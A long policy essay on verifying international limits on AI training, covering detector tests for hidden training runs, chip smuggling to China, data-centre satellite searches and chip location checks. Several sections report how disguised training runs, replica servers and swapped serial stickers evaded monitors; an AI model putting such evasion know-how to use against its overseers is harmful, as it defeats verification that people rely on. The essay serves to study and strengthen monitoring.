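The worst outcome is military action based on a mistaken accusation. Before invading Iraq, the United States publicly asserted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, possessed biological weapons and was producing chemical ones, according to an official commission quoted in JURIST's *WMD intelligence report* (2005).

On 7 March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq after 218 inspections at 141 sites, according to a United Nations summary (2003). Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said his team needed months, not years, to resolve the remaining questions. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

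Iraq did have missiles that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and Blix's inspectors were destroying them. But this violation did not show that the much graver charges were true. Similarly, an undeclared rack of chips under an AI agreement would be poor evidence of a large hidden training run.

In March 2005, the WMD Commission (2005) reported that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed poor information, errors in analysis and a failure to explain how much of the analysis was assumption. Inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear work before 1991, which probably made the later claims easier to believe.

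In *Blood and Treasure*, Crawford (2023) expects the wars in Iraq and Syria from 2003 to 2023 to take more than half a million lives and cost more than $2.89 trillion. The error about weapons accounts for only part of this, since the total includes Syria and the invasion had other motives. Still, the harm is so much greater than in the Kara Sea or Yinhe affairs that military action should require stronger evidence than a public accusation does.

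### Does a flag mean cheating?

Cankaya cites Iraq as a warning for AI monitoring. A replayed computation may fail to match its record because the operator cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip, or because the checking software misclassified an unusual case. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

Random sampling appeals to designers because monitors need to catch only one false record. Commenters on Cankaya's draft objected that this argument works only if a flag reliably means cheating. They were most concerned about "inspector agents", AI systems that would read sampled records and judge whether the work was allowed. If these agents raised many false alarms, a cheat could persuade monitors to dismiss real alarms too, which would weaken deterrence.

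Under the sampling formula, monitors need 2,995 checks to catch an operator with 0.1% false records 95% of the time. If those checks also flag 1% of honest records, monitors would get about 33 flags from the cheating operator and 30 from an honest one. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about five, so monitors could barely tell the two operators apart. They would need about 115,000 checks to distinguish them by counting flags, with 95% detection and 5% false alarms.

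They could instead investigate each flag, which is the main reply to the objection. Suppose that every further check clears 99% of the honest records and keeps 90% of the false ones, and that errors are independent:

| Checks a record must fail before it counts against the operator | Chance of catching the cheat | Chance that an honest operator has at least one such record |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | nearly 100% |
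| Two | 93% | 26% |
| Three | 91% | 0.3% |

The probability of detection falls much less than it did in the search for hidden sites, because the cheat probably has several false records in the sample and monitors need only one to survive the second check. This check also adds little work, since it covers only about 30 records.

How well rechecking resolves a flag depends on what caused it. A random hardware fault is unlikely to recur when other computers re-run the same work, so repeated replay can show whether the flag was a false alarm. In the discussion of the draft, one critic accepted that exact replay is feasible for inference but expected it to be much harder for training. An inspector agent that misunderstands a legitimate kind of research will probably misunderstand it every time. Human experts might resolve the question, but they would have to see more of the operator's confidential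 work.

The same critic argued that the false alarm rate limits what any later procedure can prove, so designers cannot leave the problem to diplomats. This is right for flags that further checks cannot resolve. An agreed allowance for such flags would let an operator cheat within it. If the allowance were 1% of records and unresolved false alarms made up only 0.2%, the operator could falsify another 0.8% without exceeding it. Cankaya proposes testing the system before deployment to identify typical false alarms and their causes, which would let the two sides set the allowance closer to the actual false alarm rate.

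## Tests of monitoring methods on known workloads and sites

Researchers have begun to test monitoring methods on chips and buildings whose activity they already know, so they can count misses and false alarms directly. Few of these tests measure detection probability, false alarm rate and latency together, and most don't include anyone with a strong reason to evade detection.

### Satellite images of data centres

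In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and the smallest was a university cluster. This is the main test behind their view that sites become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

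Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the sample size, how many other buildings the classifier wrongly flagged, or how long a search took. Without the sample size, a 100% detection rate is hard to interpret. If the classifier found 10 large sites out of 10, the true detection probability could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The lower limit would be 90% for 30 out of 30 and 97% for 100 out of 100. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a method that detects half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time.

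The lack of a false alarm rate matters more in a search of whole countries, where even one false alarm per 1,000 buildings could produce more false leads than there are large data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the test as proof that 10-megawatt sites can be detected, not as a lower limit on detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the result assumes that nobody tried to hide the buildings.

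Analysts can also study satellite images of individual sites by hand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. At both sites, company announcements did not fully match the construction visible in the images. Such images can therefore help check a declaration, but studying two sites whose locations were already known does not give the probability of finding a hidden one.

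Epoch AI looks for candidate sites in news, rumours and existing databases, and has said that some sites would be too obscure to appear in any of them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Clymer's classifier began to fail at a tenth of that size, or 10 megawatts.

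### Telling training from inference on a chip

Monitors with access to a site still need to know what its chips are doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to recognise ML training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and data transfer, collected once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. Kimpson later used the same type of probe and chip, but trained the detector only on permitted work.

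| Test | Sample | Detection | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, about 117 chip-hours | 98.9% of training | 3.06% of other work | 5 to 30 seconds of readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 recordings of ordinary work on one chip, with 17 AI models | 97% of all recordings classified correctly | Counted within the 97% | 5 seconds of readings |
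| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one chip, with one small AI model | All 188 hidden bouts of training | One in 8.8 hours | Median delay of 3.0 seconds |

The times for the first two tests are the length of recording the classifier needs, whereas Kimpson's figure is the delay between the start of a violation and an alarm.

The false alarm rate that accompanies each detection rate would cause trouble in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's false alarm rate of 3.06% applies to 30-second windows, so if the errors were spread evenly, one chip doing only permitted work would raise about 88 false alarms a day. In practice the errors probably cluster, with some permitted workloads raising alarms constantly and others never raising any.

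The mix of work in the test also makes the classifier look more reliable than it would be in use. About 97% of the windows it flagged were training, but training made up a little over half of the test data. If training made up 1% of the windows at a monitored site, only about a quarter of the flagged windows would be training.

Kimpson's false alarm rate of one in 8.8 hours is uncertain for chips in use, because the test chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only 28 minutes. The detector raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is too short a period to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. Across 100,000 chips, that rate would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour, compared with 11,000 at the overall rate. A data centre serving users would spend much more of its time generating text than Kimpson's chip did.

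### Does a detector work outside its own test?

A monitoring body would have to apply its detector to chips and workloads that the designers never recorded. Rahman and Tajdari tested part of this by training their classifier on eight chip models and applying it to the ninth. It classified at least 99% of undisguised work correctly, whichever model they left out. A classifier trained on one consumer chip did far worse, often misclassifying more than half of the work on data-centre chips. Monitors would therefore need recordings from a wide range of hardware, but perhaps not from every chip model in use.

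New workloads seem to be harder for detectors than new chips. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their detector, one trained on ordinary workloads and the other also on disguised training runs. Kimpson tested both on new recordings from an H200. The first version flagged only 2.4% of the windows in which the chip was processing users' prompts, but it missed one hidden training run entirely. The second detected all the hidden training but also flagged every window of prompt processing.

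Neither outcome was predictable from the original results. Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of inference resembled prompt reading, so the second version failed on a kind of work it should have recognised. Kimpson recorded the current at a lower rate and filtered it differently, which may explain part of the failure. Even so, changing the equipment and AI model was enough to make a detector with 97% accuracy useless for a common type of lawful work.

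Time can have a similar effect. When Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of text generation on one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The main experiment avoided this by using recordings from several days, but it covered only one model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. An operator serving many models would have to declare and record every type of work.

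These tests also barely cover reinforcement learning, much of which consists of running the model to produce attempts at a task and then scoring them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that this part is inference and that current methods of verifying inference would probably be ineffective against it. The ordinary training runs in the three chip tests were pretraining or fine-tuning on fixed data. A classifier could keep its 98% accuracy while correctly labeling most of a reinforcement learning run as inference.

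### Results against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also tested their classifier against 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. To estimate how well it would detect new kinds of disguise, they left one family out of the training data at a time. Average detection was 92%, but it fell below 90% for five of the 20 families.

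The last round was the hardest because the designers of the disguises had full knowledge of the previous classifier. That classifier detected only 6% of cases under the most effective disguise. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on and between 43% and 87% of cases under the disguises held back from training. Rahman and Tajdari compare this round to a developer infiltrating the monitoring body and stealing its classifier, and conclude that the defender still has the advantage overall.

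Their best argument for this is that training was easier to recognise when it was spread over several chips, and a prohibited run would need far more than one. They detected at least 99.6% of this multi-chip training, even when it was disguised. However, their largest machines had eight chips, while the runs that concern governments would use thousands.

The defender's recovery also depended on Rahman and Tajdari knowing which of the disguised runs were training, which let them label the runs and retrain the classifier. Real monitors might never get such examples, because a violator who found a new disguise would not tell anyone. For a first violation with a new disguise, the relevant figures are therefore the ones from before retraining.

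Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar pattern in 680 recordings of four disguises. When tested on a disguise left out of its training data, their detector caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule raised the last figure to at least 98%. But they designed the rule around that fourth disguise, so the improvement does not show how well the detector would work on a new one. They also set the rule to add no false alarms on the original recordings, and it added some on recordings they had held back.

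But the disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69% on the models for which Gargiulo and Kulp measured it. At those speeds, a 289-day run would take between about 13 months and two and a half years, giving other methods more time to detect it. This estimate is extrapolated from a single chip.

The two methods also depend on different assumptions about trust. Rahman and Tajdari used data reported by the operator's own software, which an operator could falsify, so their rates apply only if new hardware protects the readings. A probe owned by the monitors avoids this problem, but they would have to install one on every chip they wanted to watch and guard it continuously.

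### Measuring a whole data centre

One meter on a data centre's power supply would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip, but Kimpson and colleagues have so far tested the single meter only in simulation. Besides the most effective disguise, whose results appear earlier, they tried eight others at a total of 46 strengths. The detection rate from five minutes of data was at least 95% in 43 of the 46 cases.

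The meter has to take frequent readings because the rhythm of training repeats about once a second. In the simulations, detection was close to 100% with two readings a second, but fell to 33% with one and to 32% when each reading was an average over a full second. An electricity meter that records consumption every few minutes, as a utility's might, would therefore not work for this method, although it could still show that a building uses a suspicious amount of power.

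Real sites may have a higher false alarm rate than the simulated 1%. The simulation modelled ordinary inference, but Kimpson and colleagues list several innocent activities that can have a regular rhythm, including prompt reading on dedicated servers and large batches of evaluations. They also measured a regular signal from the power management circuits of a real A100, an older Nvidia chip. They suggest that monitors keep a list of such signals for each site, which would require access to its hardware before monitoring begins.

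None of these tests measures the size of a training run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* addresses size by calculating an upper limit on how much hidden computation a given power reading would allow, rather than a detection rate.

### Training jobs split to stay under reporting limits

A cloud customer might divide a large training job among several accounts or companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could detect this. They ran no experiments, so they report no detection rate, false alarm rate or latency, and their conclusion depends on their assumptions.

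Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. The cloud companies would verify their customers' identities, record how each job uses their machines and share reports on large jobs.

Their method sets thresholds for each job's total computation, its computation per second and the speed of the connections between its servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training". The method then adds up the computation in each customer's suspicious jobs, including those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal limit, the customer is due for inspection. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest examining every job above 10²⁴ FLOP, so that the method would still count the parts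 of a split training run if each were as small as a hundredth of the limit.

The reasoning holds for a customer whose identity is known, because splitting a job does not change the total compute. Its weakness is the number of false alarms. A company running inference on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ in less than ten months. The method would then mark it for inspection even if it never trained a model, so almost every large, compliant customer could be flagged.

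Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed training run, and expect only a few companies to be large enough to need one. That is reasonable for domestic regulation of a few cloud customers. It is harder to accept between rival states, since each inspection could expose secrets, and a government that controls the cloud companies could also control their reports.

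They identify one case where the method would fail, when the separate parts of a training run hardly need to exchange data. Experiments with such training had used only a few dozen chips when they wrote, and they recommend that governments follow its progress. A good workload classifier would reduce the false alarms, and Rahman and Tajdari present theirs as the classifier that was lacking. Its false alarm rate is 3% per window, so it would need to combine results from many windows before it could clear a customer.

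### Checking outputs against a declared model

Monitors could use replay to check whether the declared model produced a given output, without having to classify the workload. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes using network taps to make the recordings for these checks.

A test of this method should report two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of honest replies that fail to match when monitors rerun the declared model. The miss rate is the share of replies from an undeclared model that match anyway. The miss rate depends on which replies monitors compare, because two different models could easily give the same one-word answer but almost certainly not the same long one.

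Exact repeatability would bring the false alarm rate close to zero, and it appears to slow computation only modestly. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports a slowdown of about 5% from making its training runs exactly repeatable, and the Chinese company DeepSeek describes the performance loss as minimal. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% slowdown is equivalent to losing about 5,000 chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggests that inference may sometimes avoid this slowdown.

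These figures weaken the objection that exact replay will be much harder for training than for inference, since both companies have used repeatable methods in full-scale training. But they do not settle the question, because repeating a computation on the same machines is easier than on a verifier's chips, which may be a different make.

### A day to wipe a rack

Another proposed safeguard is to periodically erase the memory of a rack of servers and reload only approved models. Training accumulates changes in a model's weights, so regular erasure would destroy a hidden run's progress. The operator would have to prove that the memory had been erased, for example by filling it with random data from the verifier and returning that data correctly.

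Amodo Design, which also hosted the H200 for the two current-probe experiments, tried wiping the memory of a rack. The wipe took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. That is enough to hold at least five copies of the complete state of a training run for a very large model, which takes up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, including the values that the training software keeps for each weight.

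The speed of wiping matters because wiping is meant to work together with limits on the connections between racks. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. To stop a rack from collecting and sending such updates, monitors would have to wipe it more than once a day, so a wipe that took 24 hours would leave the rack no time for other work.

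Wiping the solid-state drives apparently takes up most of that time. The trial suggests that a wipe might take about 43 minutes if designers moved the drives out of the racks. A daily wipe would then take up 3% of the rack's working time, about the same as a 24-hour wipe once a month. Nobody has shown that this works on a full data centre, and monitors would still need to check what the operator stored on the drives outside the racks.

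### Designing a trial against a determined violator

Rahman and Tajdari call their results a lower bound on what monitoring can achieve, because a real monitoring body could add better sensors to the nine readings they used. This is true of the monitoring side, but the same researchers designed both the classifier and the disguises, on a small budget. A government trying to disguise a workload would have more time, more money and probably AI systems to help. A given method's detection rate in a cooperative test is therefore best read as an upper limit on its detection rate against such a government.

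A large number of recordings does not by itself show how well monitoring would handle an unfamiliar disguise. Kimpson's 188 detections out of 188 would normally support a detection probability of at least 98%, but they all involved one chip, one small model and one way of hiding the training. For unfamiliar disguises, the relevant sample size is the number of disguises tested, and the largest in these experiments is Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families.

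A more informative trial would use separate teams to commit violations and to detect them. An independent organisation could recruit, say, 100 data centres and pay one team to carry out mock violations at some of them, using harmless models. This team would know exactly how the detectors worked, could practise against copies of them and would earn more for escaping detection. The monitors would fix their alarm thresholds beforehand and would not know how many violations to expect, or where. The organiser would keep a sealed record of what happened at each site and open it after the trial.

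The organiser would also have to define a violation in advance, for instance a run on 1,000 chips that lasts ten days. To show with 95% confidence that the detection probability is at least 90%, the monitors would have to catch 29 out of 29 such violations. With one miss they would need 46 attempts, and with two they would need 61. Showing that the probability is at least 99% would take 299 attempts without a miss, which is probably too expensive for anything larger than a few chips.

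Measuring the false alarm rate requires long periods of ordinary work, as varied as that of a commercial data centre. If 100 compliant sites ran for a month without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.36 per site per year. At that rate, a system covering 1,000 sites would raise about 360 false alarms a year. The test organiser should count alarms both before and after a second check.

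Tests of searches for hidden sites need a different design. A cooperating government could give the organiser a sealed list of every data centre in one region, including small and secret ones, and perhaps install some chips in ordinary buildings. Analysts would then search the region for a fixed time without seeing the list. They would be scored on how many sites of each size they missed, how many buildings they wrongly flagged and when they found each site. These figures are missing from the account of Clymer's test.

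The published results should show detection rates by size of violation and time elapsed, separately for disguised and undisguised cases, and the extra computation each disguise required. The organiser could withhold the details of successful disguises but still publish how often they worked.

Monitors would also need to keep testing the system after it was in use, with test cases that resemble the best disguises the violating team has found. In one of Kimpson's experiments, a detector with a corrupted reference missed every window of one hidden run, but it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a routine check would have passed it. The violating team would have to keep looking for new disguises as chips and workloads change.

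## What the records of AI chips and data centres show

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have made a lot of money by evading the rules. Enforcement of these controls is the closest thing yet to a test of chip tracking against determined opponents. The test is weak because nobody knows how many chips the smugglers moved, and American officials have little access to the places where the chips end up.

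### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which together describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second starts from the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each one sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which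 gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI repeats both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and averages the results, giving more weight to the first.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the assumed detection rate, which ranges from 10% to 80% with a median of 25%. At 10%, each documented chip implies ten smuggled chips in total, and at 80% it implies 1.25. The rate is Epoch AI's judgement rather than a measurement, and is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

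### What share left a public trace

Dividing the number of documented smuggled chips by the estimated total gives the share of smuggling that left a public trace. This share is about 43% at the median estimate, about 18% at the high estimate, and nearly 100% at the low estimate.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as documented. Two cases account for almost 90% of the documented chips. In one, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other men diverted servers through a company in Southeast Asia. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China. The next table keeps the estimated totals fixed and changes only the documented number.

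| What counts as documented | H100-equivalents | Share of median estimate | Share of high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allegations | 282,000 | 43% | 18% |
| All except Megaspeed | 171,000 | 26% | 11% |
| All except Supermicro | 141,000 | 21% | 9% |
| Chips that the model appears to treat as having reached China | 130,000 | 20% | 8% |

The last row is calculated backwards from Epoch AI's medians, since 25% of 530,000 is about 130,000. It is approximate but fairer than the first row, which divides all alleged diversions by an estimate of actual arrivals. The last row is still partly circular, because the total depends on an assumed detection rate. The black-market calculation is the only real check on that assumption, and it has a wider range.

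In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000. Epoch AI took the structure of its black-market calculation and some of its inputs from Grunewald and Fist, so the similarity of the two estimates is weaker evidence than if they were independent. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given a median estimate of 12,500 chips for 2024 if a concerted smuggling effort began, less than a tenth of their later estimate.

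Outsiders can trace little of the trade in restricted chips item by item using public records alone. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million. It also identified 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities and institutes paid, those shipments would contain about 450 chips. Together, the purchases and shipments amount to less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. These findings are consistent with the larger estimates, because C4ADS counted only chips that documents explicitly mention.

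### How long detection took

Smuggled chips that appear in public records may have been detected late. Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades, partly because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler also uncover earlier shipments. Those earlier chips count as detected even if they have been running in China for two years. The Supermicro case became public in March 2026, so half of the chips now documented for 2024 and 2025 became known only after that period had ended.

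Court records give a rough idea of latency. The dates below come from *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) and four US Department of Justice announcements: *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) and *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

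| Case | Alleged exports | Charge, plea or arrest | Months from first export | Months from last dated export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | Arrests, August 2025 | 34 | 1 or less |
| EarthMade | 2023 to 2024 | Indictment, September 2026 | 33–45 | 21–33 |
| Supermicro | 2024 to 2025 | Indictment unsealed, March 2026 | 15–27 | 10 |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 to January 2025 | Arrests, November 2025 | 13 | 10 |
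| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty plea, October 2025 | 12 | 5 |

The median time from first export to legal action is between 15 and 27 months. If a hidden AI project took 20 months to detect on average, monitors would have a 38% chance of catching a 289-day training run before it finished and a 5% chance of catching a 29-day run.

The table overstates latency because investigators usually know about a scheme before they charge anyone. In the Janford case, investigators stopped two further exports. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's suspicious customer long before the indictment. But the table can also understate latency, because it leaves out undiscovered schemes, which have already gone on for an unknown time. Five cases are too few to say which error is larger.

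Prosecutors say about $510 million worth of Supermicro's servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's ratio of chips to dollars for the whole case. If one operator had gathered and installed them immediately, it could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days, or by late August 2025, almost seven months before the indictment.

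### Inspectors who counted dummies

That August, Supermicro's compliance staff audited the customer's warehouse and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The evening before a Commerce Department inspection in December, a camera filmed the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

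The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes the use of dummy nuclear items, which is the same trick as using replica servers. An inspection that relies on counting servers and reading their stickers has almost no chance of recognising a violation, however many servers the inspectors count, because anyone can print a sticker. The replicas would have failed if the inspectors had switched on a few randomly chosen machines and tried to read the chips' IDs.

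Checks before a sale have sometimes worked better. In October 2023, a buyer claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the sale fell through after the seller noticed that another participant's company was based in China and the chipmaker could not verify the Thai customer. The companies found these warning signs within about four months, before any chips moved, but charges followed only in March 2026. Epoch AI's database leaves out known failed attempts like this one, so its figures understate what manufacturers' checks achieve.

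### How much of the world's AI compute has a known location

Researchers have also tried to locate chips that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI maps large data centres using satellite images, building permits and company documents. According to 404 Media, the sites it had identified by November 2025 held an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

The 15% figure measures coverage, not detection probability. Epoch AI had concentrated on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and was still expanding its search. The other 85% includes many ordinary data centres it had not yet examined. A better-funded search would presumably find more of them, but hidden projects would still be harder to find.

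Even after a data centre is found, its contents remain uncertain. Epoch AI estimates power consumption by counting the fans on cooling equipment, but the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. A site that appears to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents might therefore hold 50,000 or 200,000. The Federation of American Scientists, which studied mainly sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, found satellite images useful for following construction and roughly estimating capacity, but the images cannot show the chips inside.

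Ownership is easier to trace than location. In its separate tally of chip owners, Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78%) to named owners. Many of the remaining 4.5 million probably belong to companies too small to appear in the tally, so they are not necessarily hidden. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't guarantee knowing where it is. Nvidia could not find 37% of Megaspeed's chips, even though Megaspeed was a known importer.

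### Checking a chip's location remotely

Tracking would be much faster if a chip could prove its location. In the leading proposal, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. For a landmark in Singapore, this would rule out Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away.

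An operator can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer, because the signal cannot be sped up. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged this method of using reply times hard to fool for that reason, and precise enough for export controls, though much less precise than GPS. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide and that Nvidia could add the feature through a firmware update.

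CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, also describes this approach as the most practical, with physical inspections to follow up leads, but warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One weakness, which Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, which would let another device answer in its place. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. This result is promising, but it measures whether a system can recognise a chip, not whether it can locate one. It also gives little indication of error rates among millions of chips. If a weekly check wrongly rejected one honest chip in 1,000, a registry of 10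 million would produce 10,000 false alarms a week.

Smugglers could also block the messages, in which case monitors would know only that the chip had stopped responding. If 5% of the chips in a registry of 10 million broke down or went out of use each year, monitors would have to account for 500,000 unresponsive chips a year, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China. Owners would therefore have to report every retired chip and keep it for inspection.

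Location checks would still have made the Supermicro scheme much harder to hide. The replicas could not have responded to a check, and the real servers would have either responded from China or failed to respond. Weekly checks could have produced the first warning within days of the servers' departure.

American law does not yet require such checks. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to include security mechanisms such as periodic location checks and to report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill does not require a means of disabling chips, according to Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports it. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had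 called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's staff had privately told him chip tracking was feasible.

Nvidia has since partly done this voluntarily. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), it will require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for government audits. Nvidia has not published a detection probability or a false alarm rate for it, and the requirement does not cover chips that have already been smuggled. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking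 devices in AI chip shipments* reports that American investigators have used a simpler method for some suspicious shipments, hiding tracking devices among the goods.

### How a treaty might change these results

A treaty could improve on this record because the enforcement of export controls is severely constrained. Grunewald and Fist reported that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Shavit's inspection scheme would need 232 inspectors worldwide. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit the bureau's investigations inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could visit sites there, and the Chinese government would be obliged to help them.

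Under current law, American exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, which Grunewald and Fist argue encourages companies to check no more than they must. A treaty could require chipmakers to supply the data for a chip directory like the one in Shavit's scheme, so that inspectors would not have to start from rumours and customs data.

It could also settle unclear rules. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) describes about a year of uncertainty over whether American companies needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. Epoch AI's estimate excludes those chips because it covers only hardware that physically entered China. An agreement to limit AI training would have to count the chips a state controls in other countries.

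But a government would be better able to evade detection than the smugglers in these cases. Chip dealers have to advertise, and journalists found dozens of them by looking for sellers. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such intermediaries. A government could supply its own project from domestic factories or transfer chips between state-owned companies, without dealers or customs declarations. It could also give inspectors a false registry and warn a site before an inspection.

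The American prosecutions relied on evidence that a government could withhold from foreign investigators. In the ALX case, agents seized phones containing messages about shipments through Malaysia. In the Janford and Hao Global cases, they traced payments from China. Prosecutors could also arrest people who lived in the United States, which gave some of them a reason to cooperate. C4ADS found the university purchases in Chinese government records, and a government that wanted to conceal a project could stop publishing such records.

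## Estimates of how large a hidden AI project could be

The available estimates of how large a state's hidden AI project might be come from modelling how many chips the state could divert before an agreement began, and from working out how small a site must be to pass for an ordinary building. The smuggling record is no basis for such estimates, because a government that wanted to break an AI treaty would have better ways to hide chips than smugglers do.

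### Plan A's model of a hidden project

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments would track new chips from the factory, require developers to publish their research, and move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both can audit. Legal computing power would keep growing. Because neither government trusts the other, the plan needs an estimate of how much computing power each could hide.

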